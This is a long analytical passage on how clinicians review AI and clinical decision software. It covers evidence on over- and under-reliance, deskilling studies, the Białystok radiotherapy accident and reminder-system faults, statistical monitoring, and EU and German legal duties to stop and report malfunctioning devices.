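German law requires clinicians to form their own view before seeing the software's advice in CT screening for lung cancer, but doing so does not fully protect against wrong advice. Physicians in the CORA study committed to an answer first and still gave up a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. They might have given up even more if they had seen the advice first, but the study did not test this. According to *AI Consilium*, a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) found that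 AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it was used as a first or a second opinion.

The order in which doctors form an opinion and see the software's suggestion may also involve a trade-off. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made hardly any difference afterwards. A doctor who has already settled on pneumonia may resist correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. Either way, writing down a first opinion lets doctors see when the software has changed their mind, which the clinicians in the 2023 crossover study apparently failed to notice.

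### Rejecting correct advice

Doctors can also be too sceptical. In 171 decisions in the CORA study, the physician started with a wrong answer and CORA had the right one. The physicians switched to CORA's answer in 110 of these and kept their own wrong answer in 61. They wrongly gave in to CORA only 17 times. Ignoring good advice accounted for far more mistakes than following bad advice, simply because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong.

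Spitzer and colleagues found the same weakness in radiologists, who entered a different diagnosis in 6 to 25 per cent of the cases GPT-4 got right, depending on the format and on whether the explanation was sound. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who could see its answers. *AI Consilium* describes a similar pattern in two trials by Goh and colleagues (2024 and 2025). In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer, and they did not necessarily do better than GPT-4 alone.

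Experience does not stop clinicians from misjudging AI recommendations and may make the problem worse. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which experienced clinicians often dismissed AI recommendations regardless of their quality, while novices relied too much on bad ones. In the paper's own study, 24 intensive-care clinicians made treatment decisions for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with advice from an AI model on fluids and on drugs that raise blood pressure. Some clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and some accepted part of it in every decision. Others followed one part and rejected or postponed another, such as giving the fluids but not the drug. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the AI but did not make them agree with it more often.

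When a clinician follows only part of a recommendation, it is harder to say what counts as an error. If the model recommends fluids and a drug together because that combination worked in earlier patients, a clinician who gives only the fluids has chosen a treatment that the model did not recommend and that its test results don't cover. This may be good judgment if the patient's blood pressure is already recovering. But nobody can tell from the disagreement alone whether the clinician was right, especially in sepsis, where experts often disagree about the best treatment.

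### Comparing doctors with software

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that seems to strengthen the case against overriding AI. Its system, MAI-DxO, has several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right in 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who could use reference materials. A Korean news report, 박's *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), gives the number of cases as 304 and the physicians' accuracy without references as 22 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

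This is a very large difference, and MAI-DxO's ability to diagnose these cases is not in doubt. But the physicians were generalists working alone, and 박 notes that hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams. The cases were also simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish what would happen to patients.

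More importantly for output review, the figures compare doctors with software and don't measure how well a doctor reviews the software's answers. MAI-DxO was wrong in 17 of every 100 hard cases. To measure review, the researchers would have had to show physicians its diagnoses and count how many of the 17 wrong ones and how many of the 83 right ones they rejected. A physician who is right in 36 per cent of cases unaided might do well or badly at this.

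The reason is that recognising a wrong diagnosis takes different knowledge from finding the right one. Suppose the software proposes a rare parasitic infection. A family doctor might never have thought of it, yet may know that the patient has never been anywhere the parasite lives. The same doctor might also dismiss a correct diagnosis because it sounds exotic. The comparison does rule out reviewing such a system by substituting one's own diagnosis whenever the two differ. A generalist who did that would always keep their own answer, and so would score 36 per cent instead of 83.

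### What happens to unaided skill

A reviewer also needs enough skill to see what the software misses. Some colonoscopy systems mark suspected polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. If the system fails to mark a polyp, only the doctor can find it. Doctors who get used to the markings might look less carefully.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before and 22.4 per cent after (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The drop of 6 percentage points had a confidence interval of 1.6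 to 10.5.

The study compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the result. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with almost three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

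The patients differed too. Women made up 62 per cent of the first group and 55 per cent of the second. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this change should have raised the detection rate, which weakens the objection. However, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, so it isn't clear that patients were worse off.

In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors in the study may have shifted their attention to tasks the software does not do, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skill doctors need when the software fails, for example through regular practice with the AI switched off. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their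 study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for proper trials.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later prospective trial in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations in the first phase and 27.2 per cent in the third. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but this difference disappeared after adjustment for the patients and other factors. Neither group's skill changed significantly.

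Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital that withdraws a program for months more than one whose system fails during normal use. The Norwegian trial also counted polyps by size instead of confirming adenomas under the microscope, and some of its less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

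The evidence so far justifies occasionally measuring doctors' performance without AI, but it does not justify claiming that AI makes them lose their skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved later performance, though their retrospective study included only six doctors.

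### A thousand recommendations

Reviewers sometimes accept wrong recommendations and sometimes override correct ones, so the value of review depends on how often they do each. In a hypothetical example, a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are correct and 50 are wrong. Doctors review all of them and correct 30 of the 50 wrong ones, but they also replace 38 of the 950 correct ones with something wrong.

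| | Without review | With review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong recommendations that take effect | 50 | 20 |
| Correct recommendations wrongly overridden | 0 | 38 |
| Total wrong decisions | 50 | 58 |

These reviewers catch 60 per cent of the program's errors and wrongly override only 4 per cent of its correct recommendations. But because the program makes 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, their review leaves eight more patients per 1,000 with a wrong decision than if they had accepted every recommendation.

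Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if the corrections outnumber the wrong overrides:

share of recommendations that are wrong × share of those corrected > share that are correct × share of those overridden

These reviewers correct as many recommendations as they spoil when 6.25 per cent of the recommendations are wrong. If the program got 100 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, they would correct 60 and spoil 36, so review would prevent 24 wrong decisions. If it got only 10 wrong, they would correct 6 and spoil about 40. So the same doctors, working just as carefully, become less useful as the software improves, and eventually cause more errors than they prevent.

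This counts every wrong decision as equally bad, which is rarely true. Suppose the program recommends anticoagulant doses. Its 50 errors are overdoses that could cause serious bleeding, while the doctors' 38 wrong overrides only delay a correct dose by an hour and require an extra blood test. If an overdose counts as ten units of harm and a delay as one, the total without review is 500. With review it is 238, with 200 from the remaining overdoses and 38 from the delays. Review therefore reduces total harm even though it increases the number of mistakes. With these numbers, it does so whenever an uncorrected error is on average at least 1.3 times as harmful as a wrong override.

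Doctors' wrong overrides can also be more harmful than the program's errors. If the program's errors are needless blood tests, and doctors wrongly override it by withholding anticoagulants from patients who need them, the harm rises from 50 units to 400. Which case applies to a particular program depends on its task and typical mistakes, so a general duty to review doesn't settle the question.

A hospital can do better than reviewing all recommendations equally or reviewing none. For example, it can require doctors to check a disagreement with the software before acting on it. If a call to the pharmacist prevented half of the 38 wrong overrides without losing any corrections, wrong decisions would fall from 58 to 39.

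Another option is to review only the recommendations for unusual patients. Suppose these make up 200 of the 1,000 recommendations and include 30 of the 50 errors. Doctors who reviewed those 200, with the same success rates as before, would correct 18 errors and wrongly override about 7 correct recommendations. That would also leave about 39 wrong decisions, but doctors would review only a fifth of the recommendations. No one would check the recommendations for the other 800 patients, so their doctors would need some other way to learn that the program had begun to fail.

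## Signs of malfunction and the duty to stop

Sitarz and Sitarz use an accident at the oncology centre in Białystok as their example of the duty to stop. On 27 February 2001 the power failed there while a patient was lying under a linear accelerator, a machine that treats cancer with a beam of electrons or X-rays. The power soon came back, but by the time the staff took the machine out of use, five women had received many times the radiation their doctors had prescribed. Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated the accident at the Polish government's request, and the IAEA's *Accidental Overexposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Białystok* (2004) is detailed enough to show when the staff had reason to stop.

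### The accelerator in Białystok

The first patient was due to receive 2.5 grays of radiation after breast cancer surgery and had received only 0.08 when a power cut shut off the beam. The technologist operating the accelerator called the chief physicist, who restarted it, let it warm up and checked the controls and voltages, which seemed normal. At this point nobody had a duty to stop. The hospital's power sometimes failed twice a day, and the accelerator had always worked properly afterwards. The manual required staff to measure the beam after a malfunction shut the machine down, but it did not mention power cuts.

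When treatment resumed, the display showed about 100 units a minute instead of the usual 290 to 300, and the dose counter ran slowly. A duty to stop could first have arisen here, because the reading concerned the machine itself, was about a third of the normal figure, and came straight after an interruption. Instead of stopping, the physicist lengthened a backup timer from 1.3 to 1.5 minutes so that the slow counter could reach the prescribed dose.

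The display was low because a blown fuse had cut the supply to the chambers that measured the beam. The accelerator also used the chambers' signal to regulate the beam current, so a weak signal made it increase the current until the true dose rate was far above normal. A safety circuit should have prevented this, but one of its diodes had failed. The failed diode also made the green light for the dose monitoring system come on at start-up whether or not the system worked, so passing the functional check was no reason to disregard the low display.

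Near the end of the first treatment, the technologist noticed a slight asymmetry in the beam and corrected it. After the low reading, this was another reason to measure the beam before treating anyone else, although on an ordinary day it would hardly have justified stopping.

The physicist left during the second treatment for an emergency in another room. The third patient came back after her treatment to complain of itching and burning, and the fourth mentioned an unusual feeling during treatment. Either complaint could have triggered a duty to stop, especially for someone who also knew about the display. Stopping when the fourth patient spoke would have spared the fifth. The radiation oncologist on duty did not examine the three women who had reported reactions until after the fifth treatment. The fifth patient's skin showed a reaction that a dose of a few grays could not have caused. The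 physicist then spoke to the chief radiation oncologist, and the centre stopped using the accelerator.

The physicists' first measurements went off the scale. At lower settings, they measured a dose rate 37 times normal for the type of beam these patients had received. Rib samples from three of the women later indicated doses as high as 60 to 80 grays. All five patients developed radiation injuries and needed surgery.

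The IAEA did not address legal responsibility. The district court acquitted the doctor and fined the physics technician. This is at least consistent with the order in which the signs appeared, since the technical staff could see the display long before a doctor saw any injury.

The staff in Białystok had an innocent explanation for what they saw, as did staff in two other accidents that the IAEA's *Accident prevention in case of radiotherapy equipment malfunction* describes. In Spain in December 1990, a repaired accelerator showed its maximum energy whatever setting the technologists chose. They assumed that the indicator had stuck, but the reading was correct. Over ten days the hospital treated 27 patients with the faulty beam, and 15 died as a result. In Indiana in 1992, staff ignored a radiation alarm because it "often malfunctioned", and sent a patient back to her nursing home with a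 radioactive source still inside her, and she died. The Indiana staff had a hand-held meter that could have confirmed the alarm, and the physicists in Białystok had instruments for measuring the beam. A clinician who thinks a sign is harmless should therefore test that explanation before continuing, if a test is available.

### Software faults and who notices them

Software malfunctions seldom produce a sign as plain as burning skin. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigates four faults in the reminders that electronic records at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston sent to doctors.

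| Fault | Duration | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder to test thyroid function in patients newly taking amiodarone, a heart drug | November 2009 to February 2013 | A researcher, by chance, while demonstrating the system |
| No reminder to test two-year-olds for lead | 850 days | Researchers studying graphs, after the reminder had resumed |
| Floods of unsuitable reminders after a software upgrade | A few days | Many users, immediately |
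| Reminders to prescribe drugs such as aspirin to patients already taking one | 19 days | Users, almost immediately |

The amiodarone fault began when somebody changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099 without updating the reminder. Patients who were already taking the drug kept the old code, so their doctors still received reminders. The reminder was meant for patients who had taken amiodarone for at least a year, so the fault had no visible effect for the first year. After that, the number of reminders declined slowly. Wright and colleagues estimate that the system failed to issue 9,774 of about 33,000 reminders.

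The lead reminder stopped because somebody, apparently by mistake, added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status and left the values blank, so no child could meet them. The reminders for one-, three- and four-year-olds continued, so a paediatrician would still have seen lead reminders most days.

The upgrade, by contrast, caused an error nobody could overlook. A page of reminders for a healthy two-month-old boy suggested a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test. Doctors complained about the aspirin reminders almost at once, but the technical teams still took weeks to find the cause, a drug classification service that had failed after a server restarted.

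Doctors noticed when reminders appeared in error but not when reminders failed to appear. This is a serious gap in a rule that depends on warning signs. A paediatrician who receives no lead reminder may assume that the child has had the test. Limited trust permits that assumption, and nothing on the screen contradicts it. The doctor may be blameless throughout the 850 days, while children continue to miss the test.

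Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for hospitals' clinical software. Of these, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year. User reports had alerted 24 of them to malfunctions, but only 9 had found any through ongoing testing and 6 through performance reports. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The respondents came from a professional mailing list, so the survey cannot establish how common malfunctions are. It suggests, however, that hospitals relied heavily on users to find faults, including faults that users rarely notice.

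*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases from various organisations, with both false and missing alerts, so these problems are not limited to one hospital's home-made system. A common cause was how rules handled the route by which a drug enters the body. For example, a rule that treats a skin cream like a tablet may warn of an interaction that the cream could never cause.

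Researchers define malfunction differently. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* uses the word for any undesired output of an alert in a given workflow, including one that results from poor logic or a confusing screen. That definition suits a team that wants to improve its alerts, but it would be far too wide a trigger for the duty to stop, because a doctor would have to abandon a program whenever it showed an unwanted alert. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* separates errors that a program's screen design makes more likely from errors in the program itself. A list that makes it easy to click on the wrong patient needs redesigning, but the doctor can usually keep using it with care.

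### The sepsis model in Michigan

A program can also fail without anyone changing it. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems to warn staff of sepsis. According to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis in the next six hours. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient, nurses reported receiving too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off.

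*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to dataset shift. The model had learned how fever and other findings relate to bacterial sepsis in earlier patients, and the pandemic changed that relation. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the letter, chaired the hospital committee that made the decision.

Across the 24 hospitals, alerts rose sharply even though cancelled operations had reduced the number of patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* calls dataset shift a possible cause. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so some of the extra alerts may have been right. The paper adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short.

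The committee could act without settling this. Nurses had made a concrete observation, and it reached people who had the authority to stop the alerts and did so. In Boston, by contrast, Wright and colleagues found that users often knew of malfunctions while developers and the people in charge of patient safety mostly did not.

Watching for sudden changes would not have revealed another weakness in the same model. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that when researchers tested it at a large academic centre, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and generated alerts on 18 per cent of all hospitalisations. It scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Brand (2026) reports in *How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice* that the company had claimed 76 to 83 per cent. Staff cannot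 notice a decline if a model performs this badly from its first day.

Clinicians may simply learn to ignore an alert. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, one clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital said they often disagreed with the sepsis flag and could not recall ever having caught a new case because of it. That is useful evidence for whoever maintains the flag, but a clinician who dismisses the flag out of habit has little reason to pass that evidence on. The staff in Indiana also dismissed their alarm out of habit.

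Hospitals also could not count on hearing about problems from one another. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* noted that 170 hospitals and other providers had adopted the Epic model without a review by the FDA, and that nobody had to report harm from it to a central body. Brand also cites a review of 86 studies in which 81 per cent of commercial radiology algorithms did worse when researchers tested them on outside data, and 24 per cent did substantially worse. A hospital that did not validate a program on its own patients at the start cannot tell later whether the program has got worse or was never as good as its maker said. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, a study of models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury in several hospitals, notes that researchers have tested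 most such models only on past data and know much less about how they perform in live use.

### How many mistakes are too many

A doctor who finds one wrong output usually has no reason to suspect a malfunction. Suppose a program is designed to find 90 per cent of wrist fractures, and a doctor keeps track of ten patients whose fractures a specialist has confirmed. If the program works exactly as it should and its misses are independent of each other, the probability of *k* misses is

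C(10, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* patients out of ten. The doctor will see at least one miss about 65 per cent of the time. Three or more misses occur about 7 per cent of the time, and four or more about 1.3 per cent.

The probability that the program is faulty after four misses also depends on how common faults are and how bad they are, so it is not 98.7 per cent. If one program in a hundred is faulty, and a faulty one misses 40 per cent of fractures, three or more misses raise the probability of a fault from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent. Four or more raise it to about a third. Either result justifies a call to whoever monitors the program. If the program looks for a deadly condition, a one-in-three chance of a fault is also a good reason to stop relying on it until someone has investigated.

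False alarms become more likely when many doctors each count misses. If 50 doctors each follow ten confirmed fractures, on average three or four of them will see at least three misses even if the program is working properly. The chance that at least one doctor will see four or more is almost half. A hospital that switched off the program whenever any doctor saw four misses would often switch off programs that worked.

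One doctor's count also often fails to reveal a real decline. If the miss rate doubled to 20 per cent, a doctor with ten confirmed cases would still see fewer than three misses about two times in three. The pooled results of all 50 doctors would show the decline clearly, with about 100 misses in 500 cases, because a sound program would produce 70 or more misses well under 1 per cent of the time.

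Cumulative monitoring updates a score after every case, so a hospital doesn't have to wait for 500 cases to detect a decline that is obvious after 100. A common version is the CUSUM chart. To detect a rise in the miss rate from 10 to 20 per cent, a hospital could add 6 points for each miss and subtract 1 for each fracture found, never letting the score fall below zero. A miss counts for more because it is twice as likely at the higher rate, whereas finding a fracture is only slightly less likely.

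While the program works, the score falls by 0.3 points per case on average (0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 1) and so stays fairly low. After the decline, it rises by 0.4 points per case on average (0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 1). With an alarm at 30 points, the hospital would detect the problem after roughly 75 confirmed fractures. A doctor who sees ten a month would need more than seven months to reach that number, while the 50 doctors together would need less than five days. The score will occasionally reach 30 even when the program is sound. A higher alarm level makes these false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real faults.

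This method can detect a malfunction only as quickly as diagnoses are confirmed. A missed fracture may come to light within a week, but a missed cancer may take a year. Meanwhile, hospitals can monitor how many alerts a program produces, which requires no diagnosis. Wright and colleagues compared the actual number of reminders each day with the number they expected, allowing for weekends and long-term growth. The lead reminder fell short of the expected number by about 208 a day, which anyone plotting the figures would have seen within days. Wright and colleagues recommend statistical process control, which includes CUSUM charts. However, a program may produce the expected number of alerts but warn about the wrong patients, which counting would not detect.

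The arithmetic also counts all mistakes equally, but clinicians should not. The mammogram for a two-month-old boy was a warning sign on its own, because a working system doesn't make that kind of mistake. The pattern of mistakes can matter more than the total. Three misses in ten may be bad luck, but if all three involve images from the X-ray machine that the hospital installed last week, clinicians should suspect a problem with that machine.

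Doctors are well placed to notice such patterns. Finlayson and colleagues ask them to watch for conflicts between a model's output and their own judgment, and for changes in their patients or practice. A hospital may adopt a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, so that a detectable result no longer means what it did when the model was developed. Surgeons may start marking the skin before it is photographed, which can affect programs that classify moles. The committee can use such changes to decide where to look for malfunction, though they are not signs of it in themselves.

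### What the law counts as a sign

Polish doctrine refers to signals of an error in the device. Verdicchio and Perin require evident and concrete indicators that the system is unreliable. Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act applies when a deployer has reason to consider that using a high-risk system according to its instructions may result in a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The risk must exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose. The deployer must then suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay.

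The low reading in Białystok would have satisfied any of these tests, but the tests give different results when the evidence is statistical. Suppose the hospital's fracture score reaches 30 while no individual doctor has seen more than two misses. Under Verdicchio and Perin's test, a doctor who keeps using the program has done nothing wrong, because nothing was evident to that doctor. A Polish court could treat the score as a signal of error, but mainly for the people who see the chart. Under the AI Act, the hospital would probably have reason to consider that a risk exists. The Act's phrase "may result" sets a low threshold, which is appropriate for the hospital because it has the data of all 50 doctors.

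The tests also differ in what triggers them. If a fault makes a program suggest every cholesterol test twice, the device clearly has an error, but the risk may be negligible. Read literally, the Polish rule would require the doctor to stop using the program, while the AI Act might not require the hospital to suspend it. A sensible reading of the Polish rule would let the doctor ignore the duplicates and keep using the rest of the program, provided nothing suggests a wider fault.

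Conversely, a program can be dangerous without any error in it. Suppose a sepsis model performs as its maker promised, but nurses on one ward rely on it to decide whom to examine, and patients die because of the misses that were expected of it. The Polish trigger fits this case poorly, because the device is working as it should. The AI Act's trigger fits it well, and so does the German ban on using devices after a well-founded suspicion that they endanger patients beyond an acceptable degree. The German test sounds more demanding than the AI Act's "reason to consider", but it already applies to medical devices, which Article 26 does not yet do.

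None of these texts specifies how strong a signal must be before clinicians must stop using the software. A reasonable rule would require less evidence when more is at stake, and would treat signs too weak to justify stopping as reasons to report and to check more carefully. A paediatrician who sees three misses in ten cases cannot know whether the program is faulty, but reporting them takes a minute and lets the committee compare them with other clinicians' reports.

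### Who stops what

A doctor can stop relying on a program for their own patients without anyone's permission. The hospital decides whether to switch it off for everyone, and should make clear beforehand who can take that decision at night. Manufacturers and authorities can act more widely. On 2 March, Poland's nuclear regulator ordered the Białystok centre to stop using the accelerator, three days after the centre had already done so itself.

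That accident also shows why the person at the machine must be able to stop it. The physicist knew about the low reading but was in another room by the second treatment. If a technologist or nurse has to find a senior colleague first, more patients may be harmed in the meantime. Letting many people pause a system but only a few restart it is a good arrangement, because somebody can quickly correct an unnecessary pause. Stopping too early does have drawbacks, though.

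How much of the software to stop using depends on the suspected cause. The program used an old kidney result for the woman with the blood clot. If the laboratory had sent only her result late, the doctor could reject that recommendation and keep using the program. If the connection to the laboratory had failed, every patient's kidney results would be out of date, and the hospital would have to suspend dose recommendations that depend on them. It could still keep the program's allergy warnings if they use other data. In Boston, the faulty lead reminder was one of 201 active alerts, and there would have been no reason to switch off the other 200. When nobody knows the cause, the hospital should start with the wider suspension and narrow it later.

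When a reminder to test children for lead stops appearing, switching it off changes nothing. The paediatrician must instead stop treating its absence as evidence that a child has been tested, and check the child's record. The hospital must tell its doctors that the reminder has failed, because they can't discover this from a screen that looks normal.

Each program also needs a fallback. A hospital that pauses a sepsis model could return to the simple clinical rules of earlier warning systems, which are based on signs such as temperature and heart rate. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that such systems have not been shown to improve outcomes reliably, so staff may also need to examine high-risk patients more often. For a dosing program, the fallback might be a printed table and a pharmacist on call. The hospital should test the fallback before it is needed,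 including whether staff can find the table. If no adequate fallback exists, using a doubtful program while fully checking every output may be safer than having nothing, but the hospital should say openly that it is doing this and set a date to reconsider.

### Preserving evidence and reporting

People trying to get a system running again can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. In Białystok, a local engineer replaced the fuse and the diode the morning after the accident. Building work then kept the accelerator out of operation until June, and investigators never got to examine the machine in its original faulty state. The health ministry's mission estimated doses of about 8 grays, and a later mission put the maximum at 25, both far below what the rib samples showed. The manufacturer had meanwhile disputed the physicists' measurements, saying the accelerator could not produce such a dose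 rate, but the IAEA's team later confirmed them.

Software leaves even less evidence of a malfunction once somebody has installed a corrected version. In Boston, the hand-kept list of changes contained nothing about the lead reminder and the automatic log was defective, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find the extra conditions. Before anyone repairs a program, the hospital should therefore save the version number, the settings, the inputs and outputs for the affected patients, and the logs.

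The EU Medical Device Regulation defines an incident broadly enough to cover most of the faults described here. The definition includes any malfunction or deterioration in a device's performance, errors in use that its design encourages, and inadequate information from the manufacturer. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health, so a tenfold overdose can count as serious even if a nurse caught it in time. An ordinary error within the program's stated accuracy is arguably not an incident, because the performance has not deteriorated.

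The manufacturer must report a serious incident to the authority within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if someone has died or suffered an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and within 2 days if it threatens public health. These deadlines help little if the hospital never tells the manufacturer. The regulation requires member states only to encourage and enable reports from health professionals and patients. Germany goes further and requires professional operators and users of devices to report suspected serious incidents to the federal authority without delay.

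The AI Act also requires deployers who identify a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. For AI systems that are medical devices, however, the Act limits incident notifications to breaches of fundamental rights and leaves physical harm to device law. The separate duty to suspend use and give notice of a risk applies even if no one has been hurt.

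Clinicians should report what they saw without waiting for proof of the cause. "The program recommended the adult dose for three children since Tuesday's update" is enough for others to start investigating. Finlayson and colleagues add that hospitals must make reporting easy and tell clinicians what became of their reports. Clinicians who hear nothing back are unlikely to keep reporting. Reports also matter to other hospitals, since *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* observes that similar malfunctions tend to occur across organisations. A credible report from a hospital that runs the same version should count as a warning sign even if no one has noticed a problem locally.

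### Starting again

After the engineer replaced the two parts in Białystok, the accelerator's measurements were close to normal. The regulator was still right to want an explanation of the accident, an analysis of its consequences, and an examination and repair by the manufacturer before the centre could use the machine again. Normal measurements did not show how the diode had failed unnoticed or why the accelerator's current limit was high enough to permit such doses, and the start-up test would still show a green light if the diode failed again.

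A hospital should know why a program failed before switching it back on. If a changed drug code disabled one reminder, it may have disabled others. Wright and colleagues recommend testing existing rules as well as the edited one, in the live system, and having someone other than the content's author test it. The cause may also lie outside the program, as with dataset shift. There may then be nothing to repair, and the hospital has to retrain or recalibrate the model for its present patients, or wait until the old conditions return.

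A few good results after the repair are weak evidence that it worked. If the fracture program still missed 20 per cent of fractures, it would have about a 38 per cent chance of missing no more than one in a test of ten. The hospital could instead test it on 100 confirmed fractures and pass it only if it missed no more than 14. A program that had returned to its normal miss rate of 10 per cent would pass about 93 per cent of the time, and one that still missed 20 per cent would pass only about 8 per cent of the time. The test should include some cases of the type that revealed the fault, because the program might otherwise pass by being tested only on patients it never had trouble with.

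The hospital can gather new cases safely by running the program silently, so that it processes current patients' data but shows its output only to its testers. Finlayson and colleagues suggest this for introducing a model in a new setting, and it works equally well after a suspension. Doctors use the fallback in the meantime, and the hospital later compares the program's output with the confirmed diagnoses.

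Patients seen while the program was faulty still need attention. After the 850 days without lead-test reminders, a hospital would have to search its records for children who had missed the test, many of whom would by then be three or four years old. Doctors who resume using the program also need to know what went wrong, what has changed and which signs would suggest that the fault has returned.

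## Weighing routine checks against stopping at a warning sign

Under the principle of limited trust, clinicians can skip most routine checks of a device but must stop using it when they see a warning sign. This gives them more time for patients, but a fault may harm people before anyone notices it. Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on how quickly faults are discovered. If a dosing program recommends 5,000 milligrams of a drug instead of 50, the first doctor to see the figure will probably notice, but if it recommends 60, the fault could go unnoticed for months.

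### An illustrative model

In a simple model with invented numbers, a program develops a lasting fault. Each use after that has a probability *s* of revealing the fault, at which point everyone stops using the program. An affected patient is one who gets a faulty recommendation, whether or not it causes harm.

Without routine checks, the fault always affects the first patient. With probability 1 − *s* nobody notices, and the next patient is in the same position as the first. The average number of affected patients, *N*, is therefore

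*N* = 1 + (1 − *s*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*s*

If half of all faulty uses reveal the fault, it affects two patients on average. If only one in 50 does, it affects 50.

Now suppose that clinicians check the program before each use, and that each check finds the fault with probability *d*. The fault affects the first patient only if the check misses it, which has a probability of 1 − *d*. The hospital then continues to the next patient only if that use also fails to reveal the fault. So

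*N* = (1 − *d*)(1 + (1 − *s*)*N*), which gives *N* = (1 − *d*) / (1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*))

With a check that finds the fault 80 per cent of the time (*d* = 0.8), the average is about 0.2 patients in both cases. The check therefore spares about 1.8 patients when *s* is 0.5 and about 50 when the fault is harder to notice (*s* = 0.02), which is 28 times as many for the same time spent checking.

Most checks find nothing, because faults are rare. Let *f* be the probability that a fault begins at any given use, *c* the cost of one check, and *h* the average harm to an affected patient in the same units. Checking before every use is then worthwhile if approximately

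*f* × *h* × (patients spared per fault) > *c*

If a fault begins once in 10,000 uses and a check takes two minutes, clinicians spend about 333 hours on checks for each fault. When *s* is 0.5, they spend almost 190 hours for each patient spared, which few hospitals could justify. When *s* is 0.02, they spend less than seven hours for each patient spared, which is reasonable if the fault can cause serious injury.

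Checking less often may be a better use of time. If the hospital checks once every 50 uses, perhaps every morning, a fault with *s* = 0.02 affects about 23 patients on average instead of 50, and the checks take about 15 minutes per patient spared. Checking before every use instead would spare most of the other 23, but it would take about 14 more hours of checking for each additional patient spared.

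### What the model leaves out

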